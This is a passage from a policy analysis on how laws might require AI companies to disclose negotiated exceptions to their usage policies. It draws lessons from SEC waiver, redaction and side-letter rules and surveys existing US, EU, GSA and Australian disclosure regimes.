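| Side letters (struck down in 2024) | A fund's standard terms | The fund's manager | The fund's other investors would have learned the preferential terms |

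### Waivers of a company's own code

Congress created the waiver rule after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's board had allowed its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, to own stakes in outside entities that Enron used to keep some of its debts off its books. Section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a public company to disclose whether it has a code of ethics for its senior financial officers, and to report promptly when it changes or waives the code. It doesn't ban conflicts of interest like Fastow's. The SEC extended the rule to chief executives.

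A company reports a waiver under Item 5.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events between regular reports. It has four business days to do so, reduced from five (SEC, 2005). It can instead post the waiver on its website if it announced in its annual report that it would.

The SEC defines a waiver as the company's approval of a "material departure" from the code. The rule also covers implicit waivers, in which an executive officer learns of a material departure and the company fails to act within a reasonable time. A rule for AI would need to cover implicit exceptions too. If a company discovered that a police force was using its model for facial recognition, which its policy forbids, and let this continue, the police would in practice have an exception that no one had signed.

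Lawyers noticed a gap in the definition of a waiver before the SEC finished the rule. Many codes forbid conflicts of interest unless independent directors approve them, so directors who approve such a deal have arguably followed the code rather than departed from it. In December 2002 a committee of the American Bar Association, the main US lawyers' organisation, told the SEC that a finding of no violation based on "code interpretation" should not count as a waiver. Langevoort (2010) recounts in *Placebo Statutes?* that the SEC did not address the point in its final rule and apparently never challenged the lawyers' reading afterwards.

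*A Proposal to Revise the SEC Instructions for Reporting Waivers* (2006), by Madoka Mori, describes companies that, as a result, don't report approvals at all, so investors don't learn of the conflict in time. Mori also cites a corporate code that states explicitly that an approval is not a waiver. Enron's code had let its board approve conflicts, so on the lawyers' reading, the law might not have required Enron to report the decision that prompted its passage.

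Anthropic's usage policy has the same structure, since it includes the clause on government customers. Under a rule modelled on Section 406, Anthropic could argue that a tailored contract follows the policy and is not an exception.

### How many waivers companies reported

In *Placebo Ethics*, Rodrigues and Stegemoller found that 200 randomly selected companies had reported a single waiver in five years. The reason could have been that hardly any officers had conflicts of interest, so the researchers looked for another record of such conflicts.

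They found one in Item 404 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of disclosure rules. The current text, in eCFR's *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons*, requires companies to describe their dealings with insiders. Truth on the Market's *Disclosure of Ethics Waivers under SOX* (2010) explains that companies do this in the proxy statements they send shareholders each year. For example, if a proxy statement showed that a company had rented offices from its chief executive, and the company's ethics code forbade such deals, the company should also have reported a waiver.

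The comparison turned up 33 cases in which a company appeared to have broken the rule. In another 70, about twice as many, the company avoided breaking the rule by having a code too weak to forbid the conflict.

The real numbers may be higher, because Item 404 also depends on companies reporting on themselves. *Strategic Compliance* (Min, 2023) notes that companies must disclose insider deals even when their own policies exempt those deals from review, but tend to disclose only those that a board committee has approved. An outsider can't tell whether a company that reports no deals is hiding some.

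The waivers that companies did report were mostly harmless. Rodrigues and Stegemoller found only 36 in SEC filings over six years, and share prices generally didn't react to them. In *From Loyalty to Conflict*, Rodrigues (2009) had earlier found four in the filings from the first half of 2007. One let a chief executive give shares to charity while the company barred trading. Another covered managers' occasional use of a private plane that some of the company's officers and shareholders partly owned. These counts exclude any waivers that companies posted only on their websites.

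Later filings look much the same. In *A thematic analysis of code of ethics disclosures*, Cullinan, Holowczak and colleagues studied all 2,121 filings made under Item 5.05 from 2004 to 2020. The number fell in later years, and most came to be routine updates and clarifications of the code. They found no significant effect on share prices but a significant effect on trading volume and volatility, so investors may still disagree about what the filings mean.

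Rodrigues points out that the rule may deter boards from granting waivers they would have to announce, a benefit these counts can't show. Deterrence can't fully explain the counts, though, because the 33 apparent violations were deals that went ahead. Venzuela (2016), in *Study validates effectiveness of Sarbanes Oxley 406 Financial Code of Ethics*, reports that companies whose senior financial officers adopted a code had to correct their published earnings less often. That is evidence for having a code, not for disclosing waivers of it, and careful companies may also be more likely to adopt one.

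Langevoort doubts that a tougher rule would have exposed the worst conflicts, since executives who are hiding something won't describe it accurately. On this view, a duty to disclose is useful mainly because it provides grounds for legal action once the truth comes out. The same could be true for AI. Under such a duty, a company that concealed an exception could face a penalty after a leak, whereas today it would face only embarrassment.

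### Exemptions that need public notice first

The Investment Company Act of 1940 regulates mutual funds and similar investments in great detail. Section 6(c) lets the SEC exempt a fund from almost any part of the Act if this is in the public interest and consistent with protecting investors. The process is much more open than the one for ethics waivers:

1. The fund files a public application. It identifies the provisions it wants an exemption from, argues for the exemption and proposes conditions.
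2. The SEC publishes a notice that summarises the application.
3. Anyone with an interest in the matter has a few weeks to request a hearing.
4. If the SEC decides that no hearing is necessary, it usually grants the exemption in a public order.

Exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade on a stock exchange, started this way in the United States. They didn't fit the Act, so each sponsor needed its own exemption. The SEC issued more than 300 exemption orders from 1992 onwards. In 2019 it turned the usual conditions into a general rule, so most new funds no longer had to apply. Because the orders were public, later applicants could copy them and the SEC could see which conditions had become standard. Published AI exceptions could develop into verified-access programmes in a similar way.

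Funds apply for these orders because they would break the law without them. A company can waive its own ethics code without anyone's permission, and the waiver works just as well if the company never reports it. This probably explains much of the gap between the hundreds of public orders and the 36 reported waivers, although the two schemes cover very different events.

The SEC's staff also publish their letters interpreting the law for particular companies, though a company can ask them to wait up to 120 days. A fund therefore can't keep a favourable ruling secret by calling it an interpretation.

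### Contracts with missing terms

A public company must generally report an important contract outside its ordinary business within four business days of signing it. The company files the contract's text then or with its next regular report, and may redact some terms under Item 601 of Regulation S-K.

Until 2019 a company that wanted to redact a contract had to ask the SEC first and supply an unredacted copy. If the SEC refused, the company had to file the contract again without the proposed redactions, according to the law firm Troutman. Since then companies have decided for themselves what to redact. At first they could redact information that was immaterial to investors and likely to cause competitive harm if published. Troutman's *SEC Eliminates "Competitive Harm" Requirement for Confidential Treatment of Material Contracts* describes how the SEC later dropped the competitive harm condition,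 after the Supreme Court's food-stamp ruling had loosened a similar test in freedom of information law. Now the information only has to be immaterial and of a type that the company keeps private.

Companies must still mark each place where they omit text, and SEC staff can ask to see the full contract. Gibson Dunn, another law firm, notes that the SEC publishes its opening and closing letters in these reviews but not the staff's comments or the company's answers. Outsiders can therefore learn that the staff reviewed a contract, but not what they objected to.

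SMU Cox's *Redacted* (2023), a summary of work by accounting researchers Anne Thompson, Oktay Urcan and Hayoung Yoon, reports that redactions became 23% more frequent after the 2019 change. To test whether the missing terms mattered, the researchers measured how quickly share prices absorbed new information in the 253 trading days after companies filed contracts between January 2007 and April 2019. Prices adjusted more slowly when the contract was redacted. Company insiders also bought and sold significantly more shares just after their company filed a redacted contract, presumably because they knew what it said.

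Their paper, *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* (2022), reports that this insider trading became more pronounced after 2019, but the delay in prices did not. It also calls the two conditions in the 2019 rule inherently contradictory. A company might redact the price and quantity in a supply contract because a competitor could use them, but an investor would probably want them for much the same reason.

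Han's doctoral dissertation, *The Unintended Consequences of Deregulating Confidential Treatments* (2026), suggests that companies' motives changed too. After 2019, redaction had less to do with how much competition a company faced and more with how needlessly complicated its other reports were. Both studies compare the years before and after the change, so other events around 2020 could account for part of the difference.

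Prior approval hadn't worked perfectly either. A study of companies' requests to the SEC for redactions concluded that some redactions protected business secrets and others hid bad news (summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?*, 2022).

### Side letters and the 2024 ruling

Investors in private funds, like hedge funds, often negotiate side letters. These are separate agreements that give one investor better terms than the fund's standard documents, such as lower fees or a right to withdraw money early. JD Supra's *The SEC’s New Private Funds Rules* explains that managers use side letters to attract early, large or strategically useful investors. Side letters can hurt the fund's other investors, who may bear more of the losses if the fund runs into trouble and a favoured investor gets out first.

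In August 2023 the SEC adopted rules that restricted some kinds of preferential treatment by private fund managers and required managers to disclose such treatment, as Paul, Weiss' *Fifth Circuit Vacates Private Fund Adviser Rule* describes. Managers would have had to tell the fund's other investors, not the public. Six trade associations challenged the rules, and on 5 June 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck down all of the rules in *NA of Private Fund Managers v. SEC* (2024). The three judges were unanimous, according to Freshfields' *Fifth Circuit Vacates SEC’s New Private Fund Rules*.

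The judges didn't decide whether disclosing side letters was a good idea. They held that Congress had never given the SEC the power to require it. The SEC had relied on two sections of the Investment Advisers Act:

- Section 211(h), which Congress added in 2010, lets the SEC restrict certain sales practices and conflicts of interest. The court read it as protecting retail customers, meaning ordinary members of the public. Investors in private funds are mostly institutions and wealthy people.
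- Section 206(4) lets the SEC make rules to prevent fraud. The court held that such rules need a close connection to fraud and that these had none. As JD Supra's *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Vacates the SEC’s Private Fund Adviser Rules* explains, the court reasoned that a manager's client is the fund itself, so the manager owes its duty of disclosure to the fund and not to the investors.

The court also pointed out that Congress had deliberately left private funds out of the Investment Company Act and its detailed requirements.

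This reasoning could defeat a US agency's attempt to stretch an old statute to cover AI exceptions. An AI company could argue that it owes its customers an accurate contract but has no duty to the public. Congress could answer that argument by passing a law that explicitly requires disclosure, which the ruling does not prevent.

Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Vacates SEC Private Fund Adviser Rules in Full* (2024) notes that some investors had already used their own side letters to negotiate rights similar to those in the rules. A large customer of an AI company could likewise insist on knowing what other customers get, but someone whom an agency tracks with the company's model has no contract through which to demand this.

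The European Union's directive on alternative funds bars managers from giving any investor preferential treatment that the fund's own rules don't disclose (*European Commission’s Retail Investment comparison to AIFMD*). The directive's chapter *Transparency Requirements* adds that managers must describe the treatment and the type of investor who gets it. The EU kept the disclosure duty when it amended the directive, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Carey Olsen.

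A manager can comply with the duty to disclose without naming the investor or publishing the side letter. According to *Side letter terms*, by AIMA, a trade body for fund managers, the usual interpretation is that the fund's documents list the types of preferential treatment investors might get, and investors can obtain a description of any specific treatment granted.

For AI, a general list would add very little to a clause like Anthropic's. A description of what each type of customer actually received would be much more useful, and a company could publish it without disclosing its contracts.

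### What AI companies would probably do

Suppose an AI company's usage policy forbids tracking people without their consent. A border agency has bought phone data and wants to use the company's model to track travellers with it. A new law requires the company to publish any exception to its policy.

The company could decide that "tracking people" doesn't cover data without names attached, and record this as an interpretation. It could report an exception but redact the description of what the agency may do. It could also rewrite its public policy to forbid only "unlawful tracking", so that the agency wouldn't need an exception.

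Relabelling is the easiest of these to predict, because lawyers proposed it for ethics codes before the waiver rule took effect. Nobody seems to have measured how many of the missing waivers it explains. AI companies would have many opportunities to relabel, since words such as "surveillance" and "weapon" are at least as open to interpretation as "conflict of interest".

The evidence on redaction is good but shows a smaller problem. A 23% rise is a real change in behaviour, but it does not mean the system has collapsed, and a redacted contract still shows that a deal exists and where text was removed. Redaction could easily be a bigger problem in AI contracts, because the terms people most want to read are also the ones a company or government customer has most reason to hide. A military customer could also cite national security.

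Vaguer policies would do the most damage, and the 70 weak codes in Rodrigues and Stegemoller's sample are the best evidence that companies would adopt them. But some of those codes may have been reasonable, if Langevoort is right that a sound code needs to ban only unfair or hidden conflicts of interest. Some may also have been weak before the law. Rodrigues cites Joshua Newberg's finding that companies made only relatively modest changes to their codes in response to it.

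However, the incentive was real. Rodrigues quotes a guide for practising lawyers that advised that "the less frequently a [c]ompany needs to grant waivers, the better", but also warned against writing a code solely with that in mind.

Min's research helps explain when companies weaken their rules. Among 101 policies on deals with insiders at large US companies, 78% left whole categories out of their definition of such deals, and 70% let the company's own lawyers or managers decide which deals an independent committee would see. Only 8% did neither. But most of the insider trading policies Min studied were stricter than the law. Min's explanation is that companies write stricter policies where they expect enforcement. Regulators can detect insider trading fairly easily and punish it severely, whereas a harmful deal with an executive is hard to spot from outside.

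AI exceptions look more like deals with executives, because they are in private contracts, often for classified work, and outsiders can hardly ever detect them. On Min's theory, a disclosure duty with weak enforcement would push companies towards lenient policies. Some users and employees put pressure on AI companies in the other direction because they care about the companies' rules, as the reaction to OpenAI's military contract showed. A company that deleted its ban on surveillance might lose customers, but replacing the ban with vaguer wording would attract much less notice.

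A rule tied to each company's own policy would also be unfair. One company might ban surveillance but make a single exception for a border agency, while a competitor with no ban sells surveillance tools to ten agencies. Only the stricter company would have to disclose its deal and answer for it. This is a realistic outcome, since few of the developers in Klyman's study banned surveillance.

### Rules that would be harder to avoid

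Rodrigues and Stegemoller recommend replacing the waiver rule with a requirement that companies immediately disclose any deal with their top three officers, whatever the ethics code says. An equivalent law for AI would list the uses that matter, such as choosing military targets or analysing bulk data about a country's own citizens, and require disclosure of any contract that permits one. The company would then have to disclose the border agency's contract however it worded its policy, and the competitor would have to disclose all ten of its contracts.

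Lawyers would still argue about the definitions, but the company could no longer settle the argument by rewriting them. A regulator could also publish its interpretations, as the SEC's staff do. Legislators would have to keep the list up to date, and would probably miss some uses at first. The law could catch those by also requiring disclosure whenever a customer's safeguards are looser than those ordinary customers get. For ethics codes, Mori proposes that companies report every conflict of interest they approve, not only the approvals they consider waivers. A similar rule for AI usage policies would help with exceptions that a policy allows in advance.

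Redaction needs a different remedy. The law could name the terms that a company may never redact, including the permitted use, the limits on it, and who prevails if a safeguard blocks something the contract allows. The company could redact other terms if it gave the regulator a full copy. Reviewing every redaction in advance would be slow and, as the SEC's old system shows, would still miss some problems. Spot checks would cost less, and they would work better if the regulator published its findings, which the SEC doesn't do.

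The law could also make disclosure a condition of the exception. Exemptive orders and the EU's ban on undisclosed preferential treatment both work this way, whereas a company can waive its ethics code first and report the waiver later, or not at all. If a clause permitting surveillance had no legal effect until the company published a notice, the agency would also have a reason to make sure the notice was published. This would work less well for an urgent military need, so the law might have to allow late notice in emergencies.

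Finally, someone has to be able to notice a missing report. Rodrigues and Stegemoller could find missing reports only because two separate rules covered the same deals. For AI, the law could require the company and the government customer to file separate notices, so that a regulator or journalist could look for contracts that appeared in only one set of notices.

A cross-check like this works only if both rules stay in force. In January, Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, asked for comments on cutting requirements that companies disclose immaterial information. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), proposed in November, would amend Item 404 and other rules. If the final version required companies to disclose fewer deals with insiders, researchers would find it harder to repeat the comparison that exposed the missing waivers.

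## What AI and procurement law already requires companies to disclose

No law in force in the United States or the European Union clearly requires an AI company to tell the public about a negotiated exception. Several laws require companies to publish safety plans, describe their usage policies to regulators, or warn government customers when safeguards weaken, but a company could do all of this without making an exception public.

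| Law or rule | Who might learn of an exception | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The public, if the exception makes a published safety statement false and someone finds out | Concerns only catastrophic risks, and not those from lawful federal activity |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Regulators, and businesses that build on the model | Excludes purely military and national security systems |
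| Federal Trade Commission Act | The public, through a case about a misleading claim | No duty to publish anything |
| General Services Administration clause | The government customer | No notice to the public |
| Federal rule on agency waivers | The public gets a summary of each waiver | Covers agencies' exceptions to federal rules, not companies' exceptions to their own |

### Safety frameworks in California and New York

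California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it reduces the danger, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the model from theft.

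The framework covers catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. An exception that lets an agency analyse intercepted messages would rarely create such a risk, so it needn't appear in the framework. The definition also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", which covers most of the exceptions people argue about.

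SB 53 also requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, which comes closer to covering usage policies. The report must list the model's intended uses and any "generally applicable" restrictions on them. A negotiated exception is not generally applicable, so a company can list its ban on surveillance, leave out the one customer who is exempt, and still have published a complete report.

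Some negotiated exceptions could lead a company to violate the law's ban on false statements. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not make one about its compliance with its own framework. Suppose a framework states that every copy of a model runs behind a filter for biological weapons, and the company then removes the filter for a private laboratory. If the company keeps repeating the statement, it is making a false claim about an important safeguard. The law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, but a company would find it hard to argue that this exception applies when it removed the filter itself.

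A careful company would avoid the problem by stating in its framework that exceptions are possible. Anthropic did this before the law existed. Its October 2024 framework allowed it to share a model that had reduced safeguards with "trusted users", provided it set criteria and showed that other controls gave equivalent assurance. Readers could learn from this that such exceptions were possible, but not whether any existed.

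Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, though they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. If the Department of Defense and a developer agreed to a contract clause keeping safeguards secret, the developer could argue that the clause overrides its duty to publish them.

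As amended, New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to supervise them. But granting an exception isn't a safety incident under either law, so faster reporting wouldn't reveal one.

### What the European Union's regulators can see

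The EU AI Act requires a company that provides a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, on request. The company must also give a shorter set of documents to businesses that build the model into their own products. Both sets must include "the acceptable use policies applicable".

It is unclear whether that phrase covers an exception. A regulator could argue that a contract addendum loosening the policy for one customer is itself an applicable policy, especially since the Act uses the plural. The company could reply that the phrase means its standard rules. The company's reading is easier to follow in practice under the code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, because the code's documentation form requires only a link to the policy, a copy of it or a statement that none exists. The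 AI Office can request more information, but it would need a reason to suspect that an exception existed.

Even under the regulator's interpretation, the public would learn nothing directly. The code only encourages companies to consider publishing the documentation, and officials who receive it must protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

The Act doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a targeting tool for a European army falls outside it. It is less clear how the Act treats the general-purpose model underneath, because the exclusion refers to systems and the documentation duty applies to models. A company that sells the same model to hospitals and armies would still have to give the regulator documentation for it, but could argue that the army's special terms concern the excluded system.

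The EU AI Act does not exclude ordinary police work. If a company let a French police force use its model for facial recognition, which its usage policy forbids, the AI Office would have a decent claim to see the terms. The Act also restricts some police uses, regardless of what the company has agreed to.

### When a hidden exception could be deceptive

American consumer protection law penalises misleading claims but doesn't require companies to publish their terms. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

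If an AI company advertises that nobody may use its model to track people but has privately allowed a border agency to do so, the claim is false and a reasonable subscriber would believe it. Materiality is harder to show because the subscriber gets the same chatbot either way, but people do choose products partly for how the maker treats others. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court let a man sue under state law over Nike's statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories, although those conditions didn't change the shoes. The reported rise in ChatGPT uninstalls after OpenAI's military deal would help a lawyer argue that AI users also care how a company's conduct affects others.

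The argument is weaker when the company has published only a usage policy. Such a policy is mostly instructions to its reader, and "you may not track people" doesn't plainly promise that nobody else may. Facebook's experience suggests that regulators may not pursue even a stronger case. The company had said publicly that its rules applied to everyone, but in 2021 The Wall Street Journal revealed that a programme called cross-check had shielded prominent users from normal enforcement. The programme covered at least 5.8 million accounts in 2020. The FTC is not known to have brought a deception case over it.

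Anthropic's policy would be even harder to challenge, because Anthropic warns readers in its clause on government customers that some agencies may have different terms. OpenAI's provision for approving national security work has a similar effect.

Still, Anthropic's clause protects less than it might seem to. It covers only governments, so a secret exception to the tracking ban for a private data broker would contradict the policy. So would a government exception whose safeguards nobody at the company had assessed. The clause also wouldn't excuse a flat denial made elsewhere, because the FTC considers the overall impression a company creates, and its 1983 statement warns that fine print may not correct a misleading headline. If the reports about the adjusted terms are right, Google's reassurance about Project Nimbus is the kind of statement most exposed to this argument.

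A company can therefore protect itself fairly well by reserving the right to make exceptions, and it has no legal reason to describe them. Enforcement is also limited. Any case would probably start with a leak, and the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim under Section 5. Private citizens can't sue under the FTC Act, though they can under many state laws.

### The General Services Administration's clause

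The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which much of the US government buys software. In March 2026 it published a draft clause about as broad as the Defense Department's any-lawful-use memo. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given agencies an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". It would have barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies", though it wouldn't have required the supplier to retrain the model. The clause would also have overridden conflicting commercial terms.

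Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, a law firm's analysis, read this as overriding vendors' safety policies. It gave the example of a 200-person company selling a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to answer for its AI provider's compliance, even though its only agreement with the provider might be a click-through form it couldn't negotiate.

The March draft would have created one of the widest exceptions in American government, and one of the best disclosed. GSA publishes its standard clauses, so anyone could have read the exact permission and known that it applied to every agency buying on those terms. The draft's last paragraph removed some of that disclosure by letting an agency and a supplier revise the licence when placing an order. A supplier that negotiated its ban on surveillance back into one order wouldn't have had to tell anyone outside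 the deal.

GSA dropped the sweeping licence in its second draft, published for comment in June as *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the new draft also let contractors keep trade secrets out of the documents they give the government. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) notes that anyone processing government data through a language model would still have substantial obligations.

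The final version took effect on 19 October. It is a class deviation, so GSA can use it in contracts now and hold a formal rulemaking later. A return to the any-lawful-purpose licence isn't among the main changes since June that Will (2026) describes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, a report for the trade publication FedScoop.

The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that the clause still takes precedence over any conflicting contractor policy or terms of service. That precedence matters less without the licence, because a usage policy that forbids surveillance doesn't obviously conflict with a clause about protecting data. The ban may therefore survive unless the agency negotiates an exception.

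The final clause does require some disclosure, all of it to the government:

- Within seven days, a contractor must report any material change that materially weakens "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints", increases bias or makes the model's answers worse.
- Within 72 hours, it must report a material violation of the clause.
- It must supply documentation on request, including its methods of testing for political bias.

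The seven-day rule is the only one of these that directly concerns loosened safeguards. It would help an agency whose supplier had weakened a filter without asking. But an agency that negotiated the change already knows about it, and the clause does not require it to tell anyone else.

The clause may even make disclosure harder. It defines "Government Usage Context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that either reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities or methods. Records can meet this test in combination even if no single one does, which is the mosaic argument written into a contract. Tillipman had proposed a similar test for deciding which data to protect. Such a test makes sense because a supplier's logs could show which investigations an agency was pursuing, but the clause's definition would also give a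 supplier a reason to refuse when a journalist asks how an agency uses its model.

None of this reaches the Defense Department's Other Transaction agreements.

### How industry and critics responded

Companies objected mostly to being responsible for things they couldn't control. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) describes more than 75 comments on the June draft. Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for another company's model. It urged GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the agency had no authority to impose a government-wide rule. Nvidia worried that the duties would fall on publishers of open models who never handle government data. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but asked for a clearer scope and a phased timetable.

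GSA addressed some of these complaints. The final clause binds subcontractors only if they handle government data, and it doesn't apply to AI that a contractor uses only for its own work. GSA also removed most of the language on "unbiased AI principles", which had barred suppliers from building partisan judgments into their models. Tillipman responded "Hallelujah", according to the article of that name (Will, 2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final terms a significant improvement.

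Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, was less comfortable because the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". She feared that officials could use that vague phrase to reject a supplier whose output they disliked. This matters for negotiated exceptions because a supplier that can lose a contract over an undefined standard is in a weak position to insist on a limit. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but thought parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of government work.

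### Waivers that agencies have to publish

Federal agencies already have to disclose one kind of AI exception. The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, broadly, systems that play a main part in decisions affecting people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its effects in writing, monitor it, and give people a way to appeal.

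An agency's chief AI officer can waive one of these practices for a particular use. The officer must first determine in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency reports the waiver to the budget office and publishes a summary with the justification.

Publishing waivers from federal AI practices would rarely expose a negotiated exception. If an immigration office got a company's permission to use its model to predict who will miss a hearing, but followed every federal practice, it would have no waiver to publish. The rule is more useful as a model for a law on exceptions, because it shows that the government can publish the existence of an exception, the category of use and the reason for it without releasing a contract. A version for companies could also require them to say when they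 have no exceptions, so that readers wouldn't have to guess what silence means.

The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems, which federal law defines to include systems used for intelligence, for commanding military forces, or as part of a weapon. It can therefore apply to army payroll software but not to software for choosing targets.

### Bills and the defence authorisation act

Congress has so far preferred to limit what the military may do with AI, or to require reports to its own committees. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, on which OpenAI's weapons clause relies. The act for 2025 adds a related requirement for annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The committees should therefore find out if the Department loosens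 the directive, but neither provision requires the Department to publish the terms it agrees with an AI supplier.

In March 2026, after the Department's dispute with Anthropic, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act. It would bar the Department from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to launch nuclear weapons. A law like this would make some exceptions irrelevant, since no contract could permit what it forbids, but it wouldn't require anyone to disclose the others.

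Campaigners also hoped to use the annual defence bill. Axios reported in April that Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, was pressing for more transparency about AI companies' dealings with the Pentagon. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another group, wanted Congress to verify AI systems before the Pentagon awards a contract. It also proposed a "five-second rule" for weapons, arguing that a person with less time than that can only rubber-stamp the machine's choice.

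By early December 2026, Congress had not passed the new defence bill, and no requirement to publish the terms of military AI contracts is known to have become law. Bills still pending when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### How well AI disclosure duties work in practice

Governments could demand more disclosure through their own contracts without waiting for legislation, but they seldom do. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari analysed AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate. Only 5.3% addressed transparency, and 2.4% fairness and accountability.

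Australia's government requires most central agencies to publish a statement on how they use AI. Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, searched the covered agencies' websites in November 2025. They found 101 statements and 72 agencies without one, so about 42% of agencies appeared not to have complied more than a year after the policy first came out. The researchers counted only documents with a name close to "AI transparency statement", so some of the 72 may have published the information under another title.

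The statements themselves are short, with a median of 498 words, and they cover some subjects much better than others:

| Subject | Share of statements that mention it |
|---|---|
| Compliance with regulations | 100% |
| Monitoring of AI systems | 92% |
| Areas in which the agency uses AI | 80% |
| Effects on the public | 74% |
| What the agency means by "AI" | 41% |

Without these definitions, agencies can decide for themselves what to report. The Australian Taxation Office states that it doesn't count rules-based analytics as AI. Pan and colleagues point out that a system could learn its rules from data and then apply them mechanically, and so go unreported even though it kept the flaws it had learned. A company would have the same freedom to decide which contract terms count as "exceptions".

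Agencies that deal with vulnerable people tended to list what they don't do with AI. Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits, states that it doesn't use AI to process claims and that humans make the final decisions. This commitment is useful, but Pan and colleagues found that such statements generally didn't explain how human review works.

The researchers also judged the statements hard to read. They scored the reading level as equivalent to some college education, which is stronger evidence than their finding that no statement used simple words. That finding relied on GPT-5, which flagged words such as "assess" and "prepare", and the researchers checked only ten of its judgments by hand.

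Australia's policy exempts defence bodies and intelligence agencies, so even full compliance would have left out the customers most likely to hold negotiated exceptions.

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) found a similar unevenness in what American suppliers disclose about themselves. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 state and local public bodies, asks AI vendors to complete a FactSheet of 23 open questions. The study draws on 39 completed FactSheets and interviews with 19 people who write or use the forms.

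The vendors did best at explaining what their products are for and where they shouldn't be used, with 16 of the 39 earning the top mark. They did much worse on evidence. Twenty-one reported no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. It is mildly encouraging for a rule on exceptions that vendors described permitted use most clearly. But a company that lets one agency track people has a reason to hide it, unlike a company selling software for building permits.

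The interviews help explain the gaps. The coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, and some vendors treated theirs as advertising. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" that saw it. Governments wanted to use the FactSheets to check quality and risk. The coalition's reviewers mainly checked that the answers were complete, so vendors faced little consequence for vague answers.

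Some buyers got more information by asking vendors privately. One agency official described a vendor that gave an honest but imperfect answer because it "felt safe in the relationship". Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that FactSheets work better as the start of a conversation than as a finished assessment, and recommend adding tests or outside evaluation. Their findings support disclosing exceptions in two parts. A company could publish the permitted use and its limits, which vendors can evidently describe in public, and give an overseer the test results and known weaknesses it would probably not publish.
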